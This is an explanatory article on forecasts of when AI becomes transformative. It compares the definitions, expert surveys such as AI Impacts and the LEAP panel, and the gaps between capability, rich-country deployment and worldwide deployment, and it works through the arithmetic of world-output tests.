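# Forecasts of when AI becomes transformative, in rich countries and worldwide

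## What is being forecast, and for whom

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will change economies and daily life as deeply as farming or the steam engine once did. Some forecasters poll AI researchers, some run forecasting tournaments, and some extrapolate from computing power and test scores, while economists start from what AI might add to growth. Their dates differ widely. Some leaders of AI companies expect roughly human-level AI within one to four years, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked. The report attributes much of this gap to people forecasting different things under similar names, although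 specialists who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree.

"Transformative" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary speech. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, adopted the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as great as the rise of farming or of industry. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, acknowledged that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. A smartphone is transformative in the everyday sense, but Open Philanthropy's term refers to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which took most people in the countries it reached off the land and set incomes there rising for two centuries.

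Changes on that scale could take several forms. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, lists faster growth, quicker science, new ways of forming beliefs and making decisions, and shifts in military and political power, and argues that these may arrive in different orders. In one path it describes, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. In another, growth spreads across many sectors before far more capable machines arrive.

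### Three kinds of test

A comparison with the industrial revolution is too vague to show whether a forecast was right, so forecasters instead use tests of three kinds.

An AI system passes a capability test when it can do the work, whether or not anybody uses it for that work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by this kind of test. The term generally means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, but each forecast sets its own threshold. Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. A stricter standard requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach scores systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and its designers gave a score of 57% to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. Surveys of researchers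 mostly use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Tournament organisers need something easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a verified record of accuracy. The capability test they were asked to forecast, as set out by the institute and Rose Hadshar, required a single AI system to pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions across many fields of expertise, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A system could pass all four parts without being able to run an office.

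An economic test defines transformative AI by growth in output. A follow-up survey to the tournament defined it as any scenario in which the world's real gross domestic product (GDP, the value of output adjusted for inflation) in some year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. World output grew 2.9% in 2025, according to the World Bank. At that pace it doubles in about 24 years, and at 15% a year it doubles in about five. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes rebounds, since an economy that shrinks by a fifth and then grows by a quarter has only returned to its earlier size. The definition doesn't require AI to be the cause, so such growth from any source would count.

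Sarma and colleagues mention another economic threshold, a tenfold acceleration of growth, which would mean 29% a year based on the 2025 rate. In a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "transformative effects" for a scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year.

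Some forecasts measure AI by its historical importance instead of by economic output. Forecasters judge how AI will rank by a given year against past technologies such as electricity or agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute put this kind of question to the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), using a scale called the Technological Richter Scale. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Such rankings can reflect changes that GDP misses, but two people can look at the same world and rank AI differently.

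Forecasts depend heavily on the test used, even among the same people. In the follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. They gave 3.8% for the 115% output test by the same year. The experts gave 25% for AGI and 16% for the output test. The typical superforecaster evidently thought that machines could replace human labour without world output growing 15% in a year.

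Two capability tests can also produce different forecasts. During the tournament itself, a smaller group of superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, higher than the 13% for full substitution by 2070. All these answers date from late 2022 and early 2023, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, so they are better evidence of how the choice of test affects a forecast than of when the tests will be met.

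### Four dates

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to society into three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; then widely used products and workflows incorporate it; then its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. Their middle stage makes no distinction between countries. Once it does, there are four dates to keep apart:

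- the capability date, on which an AI system can first do a given kind of work;
- the date of wide use in rich countries;
- the date of wide use worldwide;
- the date on which effects show in output and work.

In a hypothetical example, a developer demonstrates an AI system in 2027 that keeps a small company's books for a full year, including payroll and the tax return, as well as a qualified bookkeeper does and for less money. The capability date is 2027. Most small firms in Germany and Canada do not use the system until 2033, because accounting packages have to connect to it, tax offices have to accept its filings, insurers have to decide who pays for its mistakes, and owners who trust their bookkeepers are in no hurry to switch. The deployment lag, which is the time between the capability date and wide use of that capability within one economy, is six years in both countries.

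Small firms in Bangladesh and Nigeria reach the same level of use in 2045. Many of them deal in cash and keep records on paper, power and internet connections fail, and the software saves little money where bookkeepers' wages are low. The country lag is the time between rich countries reaching a given level of use and poorer countries reaching it, which here is the twelve years from 2033 to 2045. A shopkeeper in Lagos may well open the application in the same week as one in Toronto, but such access is far short of wide use across an economy.

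The effects on work might appear in German and Canadian employment figures around 2036, once firms have stopped replacing bookkeepers who retire. Effects can therefore come years before wide use worldwide. Of the four dates, the capability date comes first and the others have no fixed order. Because bookkeeping is a small trade, automating it alone would barely change GDP. GDP would change visibly only if AI took over many kinds of work in the same way.

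People disagree about how long such lags will last. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first used electricity. But they also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that capable AI systems may help with their own deployment.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and extrapolations of trends, and concluded that most published forecasts concern the capability date. Economists more often forecast the effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Few forecasts of either kind give separate dates for rich countries and the world. This is natural for a capability date, which marks when a system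 first exists anywhere. But using that date as the year working life changes in Denver assumes a deployment lag of zero, and using it for Dhaka also assumes a country lag of zero.

### Medians, ranges and conditions

A median forecast is either the year by which one forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer from a group of forecasters. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median for *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was June 2037 when 155 forecasters had answered. The forecast also put a quarter of the probability before August 2029 and a quarter after May 2059, including 11.1% after 2100. The lower quartile is eight years before the median and the upper quartile is 22 years after it, so the forecast is more spread out towards later dates. Quoting 2037 alone leaves out this spread. The forecast for a linked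 question, on the year in which world output first exceeds 130% of its previous peak, was October 2050.

A range can show how unsure forecasters are about their own answers or how much they disagree with each other, and the two types look alike on the page. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for the four-part capability test was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120; for the experts it was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. These ranges reflect forecasters' doubt about their own answers, since each participant supplied an early, a middle and a late year. Sarma and colleagues give an example of disagreement from a 2025 survey in which experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A median would hide the fact that one quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter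 only 30%.

Some forecasts give the probability of an event by a fixed year, such as the 13% for AGI by 2070. This probability doesn't imply a particular date, because a forecaster who gives 13% by 2070 might put the median in 2110 or think AGI will probably never happen.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and says that, if it does, her median year is 2050. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, but quoting 2050 as her median without the condition implies 50%. Her unconditional median is the later year by which her conditional probability reaches about 71%, because 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

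Scenarios are also conditional. Jones and colleagues describe 15% growth that would follow if AI performed a given amount of cognitive work by 2030, but they don't predict that it will. Other conditions are less prominent. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, though they acknowledge that a technical plateau, tighter credit or new regulation could break the trend.

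### World output and the countries inside it

The 115% test adds up the output of every country, which makes it look like a test of worldwide change. The arithmetic allows something narrower. If *s* is the share of world output that rich countries produce, then

world growth = *s* × growth in rich countries + (1 − *s*) × growth elsewhere.

The World Bank classes a country as high-income if its national income per person exceeded $14,375 in 2025, according to Our World in Data. High-income countries produced $71.3 trillion in 2024 (World Bank, *Gross Domestic Product for High Income Countries*), which was 63.9% of the world total of $111.7 trillion (World Bank, *Gross Domestic Product for World*). Suppose AI raises their output by 25% in one year while all other countries grow by 3%, close to the ordinary world rate. World output then grows by 0.639 × 25 + 0.361 × 3, or 17.1%, which passes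 the test.

Those shares use market exchange rates, which don't account for differences in price levels. A haircut, for example, costs far less in Dhaka than in Zurich. Exchange rates therefore overstate the economic size of high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024). Using purchasing power parity, which corrects for price levels, the World Bank's *ICP 2021* puts the high-income share at 46% in 2021, nearly 16 percentage points below the exchange-rate share. With this share and the same growth rates, world growth is 0.46 × 25 + 0.54 × 3, or 13.1%, which is below the threshold.

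| Weights | High-income share of output | World growth if other countries grow 3% | World growth if other countries do not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, 2024 | 63.9% | 17.1% (pass) | 16.0% (pass) |
| Purchasing power parity, 2021 | 46% | 13.1% (fail) | 11.5% (fail) |

The dividing line is a rich-country share of about 54.5%, and the two measures of that share fall on either side of it. The same year would therefore count as transformative or not depending on which method statisticians use to convert currencies, and the follow-up survey's definition does not specify one. With price-adjusted weights, high-income countries would need to grow by about 29% for world growth to reach the threshold if other countries grew by 3%, and by about 33% if other countries did not grow.

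The result also depends on which countries share in the boom. China, home to several leading AI developers, was classed as an upper-middle-income country in the 2021 comparison and produced 18.9% of price-adjusted world output. If China also grew by 25%, price-adjusted world growth would rise from 13.1% to 17.3%, and the world would pass on either measure.

High-income countries had 16% of the world's population in 2021, so the test can be met in a year when nothing unusual happens to the other 84%. It can also go unmet in a year when many of them see a very large change. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries had about half of the world's people and about 19% of its price-adjusted output. If their output jumped by 20% in a year while the rest of the world's grew by 3%, world output would rise by only 6.2%, less than half of what the test requires.

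## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have polled one another about human-level AI since at least 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, and Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI practitioners about extreme labour displacement in 2018. Each team wrote its own questions and found its own respondents, so different results need not mean that opinion changed. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, putting very similar questions to the same kind of researcher each time. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024.

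### Who answered

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2022 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, and had almost four times as many respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 17% of the people contacted responded in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists, but the sample could be skewed if people with strong views were more likely to reply.

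The team paid participants and limited what its invitations revealed about the survey's content. Most of the groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so the sample is unlikely to be full of enthusiasts or alarmists. But this also means most answers came from people who had not considered the question in depth.

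AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and that 2,052 people replied, about 10%. The team then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It also cautioned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. If those researchers share their leaders' short timelines, a more representative sample would have given earlier dates.

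### Two questions about the same machines

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways, putting each question to a different group of respondents. One group forecasts high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other forecasts the full automation of labour, which applies the same test to occupations and is reached "when all occupations are fully automatable". AI Impacts tells both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations.

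Both questions therefore concern the capability date, or a point slightly before it. The definition of full automation requires only that suitable machines "could be built", even if nobody has built them. AI Impacts defines feasibility more explicitly in its questions about 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Each counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

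The surveys also ask for forecasts in two forms. Half of the respondents receive fixed probabilities and give the number of years until the chance of the milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half receive fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the fixed-years version produced later dates, although someone with settled beliefs would describe the same expectations in either form. In the 2023 survey, the forecast chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% in 2040 with fixed probabilities and in 2057 with fixed years.

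### From many answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year. It then averages all respondents' probabilities for each year, and the published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of full automation by 2100 at 95%, 50% and 5%, the published date is 2100. The published date may differ from the date that a typical respondent would give.

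In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked this procedure against the 2023 data. A curve with two parameters cannot usually pass through three points, and he judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted chance was 99.98%. These errors hardly changed the combined curve, and the averaging mattered more. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found a large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. An average close to 50% then depends mainly on the relative size of the two groups, and few people in either group would give 50% themselves.

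The table shows the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%. The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 from Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (high-level machine intelligence) | Every occupation (full automation of labour) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
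| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only about one year earlier, roughly what one would expect if they had learned nothing that surprised them. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The date for full automation moved 28 years later by 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier.

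AI Impacts used both answer formats in 2022 and 2023, so differences in wording do not explain the change between the two years. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also compared only respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found a statistically significant shift on both questions. The added venues are also an unlikely cause, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held much the same opinions as the full sample.

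Forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less, partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, which left less room for movement. Across the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both 2022 and 2023, the average date moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016, even though researchers had come to expect machines that can do everything sooner.

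### Why the occupation dates are so late

AI Impacts asked separate groups of researchers for the two dates and told both groups to disregard adoption, so the 56 years between 2042 and 2098 are not any respondent's estimate of a deployment lag. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, seemed to read such a lag into the 2023 dates, and asked whether researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people to go unused for generations.

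Taken literally, the definitions imply little or no gap, because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they still could not do, let alone for half a century. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They suggest several possible explanations, some of which can be roughly tested with the published figures.

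The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations appears in the raw 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting or averaging, so those methods did not create it. According to Adamczewski, among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for every task and 70 years for every occupation.

The gap may also come from a difference in instructions. AI Impacts told respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It gave no such instruction to those who forecast full automation, so they may have allowed for wars or collapses that would delay it. This can explain only a small part of the gap. In the 2023 results, the curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, while the curve for occupations reaches only 10% in 2037. If the two groups held the same beliefs about technology,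 and a disruption would rule out full automation by 2037, the group asked about occupations must have put the chance of a disruption by then above 50%, and few people are that pessimistic about the near future of science.

The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had the hardest case they could imagine in mind when they answered the main question. The phrase "every task" covers equally hard cases but doesn't require anyone to picture one. To measure this effect, AI Impacts would have to drop the preliminary questions for a random half of the group.

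Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction, because "occupation" calls to mind licences, employers and customers in a way that "task" does not. The later dates could therefore include some deployment lag, but they can't be used to estimate it, because the amount is unknown and only some respondents would have included it.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations. The projection ignores any acceleration and covers only each researcher's own area, so it is some evidence for the earlier date but not conclusive. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still regarded the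 cause of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts as unclear when it published the fourth survey.

### One forecast instead of two

If the two questions describe the same event, their answers can arguably be combined. Adamczewski did this with the 2023 data, giving the questions equal weight although more people had answered the one about tasks. For each year, he took the median probability rather than the mean. In his analysis, the chance that machines could do all human work reaches 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

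He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 and leaving out the midpoint. Respondents also disagreed widely. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

He pools partly because of how other writers use the survey. Of 20 articles he checked that cite it, seven reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. AI Impacts itself has done something similar. When Grace (2022) announced the 2022 results, she led with 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (the later paper has 2060) and acknowledged that leaving out the answers on full automation biased the figure.

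The pooled range depends on how Adamczewski combined the answers. He has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median probability is a better summary than the average. Using the median always produces a narrower range. With averages, the range from 20% to 80% probability runs from 2031 to 2110 for tasks and from 2051 to 2843 for occupations, because a minority of respondents with very low probabilities keeps the average down for centuries. Weighting the questions by the number of people who answered them would have made the pooled dates earlier. Both published dates were earlier in the 2024 survey, so the same method would presumably give an earlier range for that year.

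The width of the range is easier to defend than its midpoint. In 2023, researchers' answers depended heavily on whether AI Impacts asked about tasks or occupations, and less on whether it gave them years and asked for probabilities or the reverse. This suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind and formed one from cues in the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subject, but add that the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate. The change in forecasts between surveys is stronger evidence than any of the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. However, it draws a new sample for each survey, unlike the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so some of the change may come from a shift in who publishes AI research.

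### A small poll from October 2026

The technology publication Cybernews ran a more recent and much smaller survey, polling 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, as the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers without peer review. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

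On that definition, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These three groups make up about two thirds of respondents. Another 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

These figures do not show that researchers have abandoned the dates they gave AI Impacts. The Cybernews definition covers only intellectual work and requires the level of one well-trained person, whereas high-level machine intelligence must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 22.3% amounts to 23 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Neither Playtech nor the French business magazine Alliancy, in *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, reports how Cybernews chose them or how many people declined. Alliancy treats the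 belief that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about what the term means.

In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents also said that reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Similarly, in an earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. These answers leave the timing open, although they are often cited as evidence for late dates. Of the 103 respondents to the Cybernews poll, 68 said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years and 54 said that it required a breakthrough, so at least 19 gave both answers.

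### Cheaper than which workers?

AI Impacts and Cybernews asked when machines will reach a given level of ability, but not when people in poorer countries will feel the effects. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. This difference between forecasters doesn't show where either group expects the machines to be used.

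Location indirectly affects both AI Impacts definitions, because they require machines to be cheaper than human workers without specifying whose wages count. Suppose a machine can pack boxes for $4 an hour. It is cheaper than a packer in Rotterdam who earns $18 but more expensive than one in Dhaka who earns $1. A respondent thinking of Dutch wages would consider the task automatable already. One who took "human workers" to mean workers anywhere would not consider it automatable until the machine cost less than $1 an hour, and would give a later date for the same technology. The published dates combine answers from respondents who may have interpreted the definitions differently.

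## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the changes in sample that complicate the AI Impacts surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Sarma and colleagues think LEAP's repeated surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

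### Who sits on the panel

The institute looked for people policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and important technical staff at AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

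Panellists receive five or six questions roughly once a month. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and superforecasters earn half that. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90. For a yes-or-no event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity such as a test score, they usually give a middle value, a low value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also write out their reasons.

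People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline it. Ties to the effective altruism movement were twice as common among the experts who answered the first survey (28%) as among those invited (14%). The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute weights the answers to restore the original proportions and found that this hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for the absence of company staff who declined if their views differ from those of the colleagues who took part.

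A forecasting question "resolves" when its organiser settles the answer. Some LEAP questions resolve from outside data, such as a published test score. Others resolve from what the panellists say in a later survey, which lets the institute ask about matters that have no agreed measure. In both cases the institute can score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy.

### AGI by 2050, on one condition

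In the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8), held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when AGI will exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

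The cost limit makes this a test of capability more than of commercial appeal. If an accountant costs $40 an hour, an AI system that costs $200 an hour for the same work still qualifies, although few firms would buy it to save money. Wide use could begin well after the panel declares that AGI exists, once the price has fallen. In countries where accountants earn less, the price would have to fall further.

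The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will reach this verdict before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the superforecasters' median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

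Because of the condition, 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives an approximate overall chance:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median near 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047.

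The result is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions. Multiplying two medians ignores any link between the answers, and experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also give later years. The calculation also assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065, but the true curve may not be straight.

Even the conditional date is later than the 2042 that researchers gave AI Impacts in December 2024 for high-level machine intelligence. The AI Impacts test includes physical work and requires a lower price, both of which should make it take longer to pass. The gap may be partly because the LEAP experts include economists and policy specialists as well as researchers, and partly because the two organisations combine answers differently.

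### A scale for historical importance

The institute also asks how important AI will be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for the most important technologies of a decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is for a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 for a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

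Panellists spread 100% across the levels, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later in Wave 8. In Wave 8, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

The panel design let the institute compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. Among those who completed both surveys, the experts' average expected level rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Many individual changes cancelled out, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level. The level superforecasters most often considered most likely also rose, from 7 in 2025 to 8 by Wave 8.

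Level 9 is close to the original meaning of transformative AI, since the institute has used both agriculture and the industrial revolution as examples of that level. Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance by 2040, but their Wave 8 answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Perhaps some of them think AI could change the world as much as farming did without outperforming the best professionals at almost everything. Also, the 35% is an average, which a few panellists with very high probabilities can raise a good deal, while the 20% is derived from medians.

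### Forecasts of use

Besides AI's capabilities, the panel forecasts its use, mainly in the United States. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, the midpoint of estimates from 1.6% to 6.6%, although panellists saw an older figure of 2%.

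The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected 9% or less, and another quarter expected 30% or more. Individual experts were also unsure of their forecasts, with a median low value of 9% and a median high value of 28%. The institute attributed 53% of the combined variation to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 47% to disagreement between experts.

The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. The experts disagreed more about medicine. A quarter thought that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%.

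These forecasts describe partial use of AI well before most panellists expect AGI, so they don't indicate how long AGI itself would take to deploy. AI assisting a worker for an hour is also very different from AI replacing the worker for that hour.

Several LEAP questions have a global threshold, but they measure what goes into AI rather than who uses it. The median expert expected annual private investment in AI worldwide to reach $260 billion by 2030, twice the 2024 figure, in a data series that leaves out much of the spending by large companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert forecast 92 gigawatts of very large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. A data centre counts the same towards that total whether it is in Virginia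 or Kenya, and it could serve customers anywhere.

In Wave 9, held in May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would lengthen the deployment lag, and one aimed at foreigners would lengthen the country lag. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The suspension did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

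### A vote reported as a probability

Using the panel's own later opinion to resolve questions caused a dispute soon after the first results came out in November 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the first version of the white paper, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

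The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not for that chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that a forecast of how panellists will vote can differ greatly from a belief about AI.

Two panellists can forecast the same vote share for "rapid" even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%. She expects 77% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% if it doesn't, so her expected vote share is 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 17, or 23%. The second puts the chance at 30%. He expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, so his expected share is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 3, which is also about 23%.

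The institute scores answers by their squared error, which rewards this kind of weighted average. As titotal objected, few people do such a calculation during a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a vote share, so the published average mixes the two in unknown proportions.

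The institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, argued that the question had to be about a vote to be scorable, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal agreed. But correcting the description doesn't show how panellists understood the question. titotal thinks a better survey would ask directly for the probability of each scenario and add a separate question about the vote for scoring.

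Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. A panellist who expected less than that had no suitable option, and the ambitious baseline may have raised other answers.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the main fault because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. The forecast date still depends partly on how soon panellists acknowledge it. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2050.

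### The 2022 tournament and the output test

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked similar people about economic growth. Forecasters worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest.

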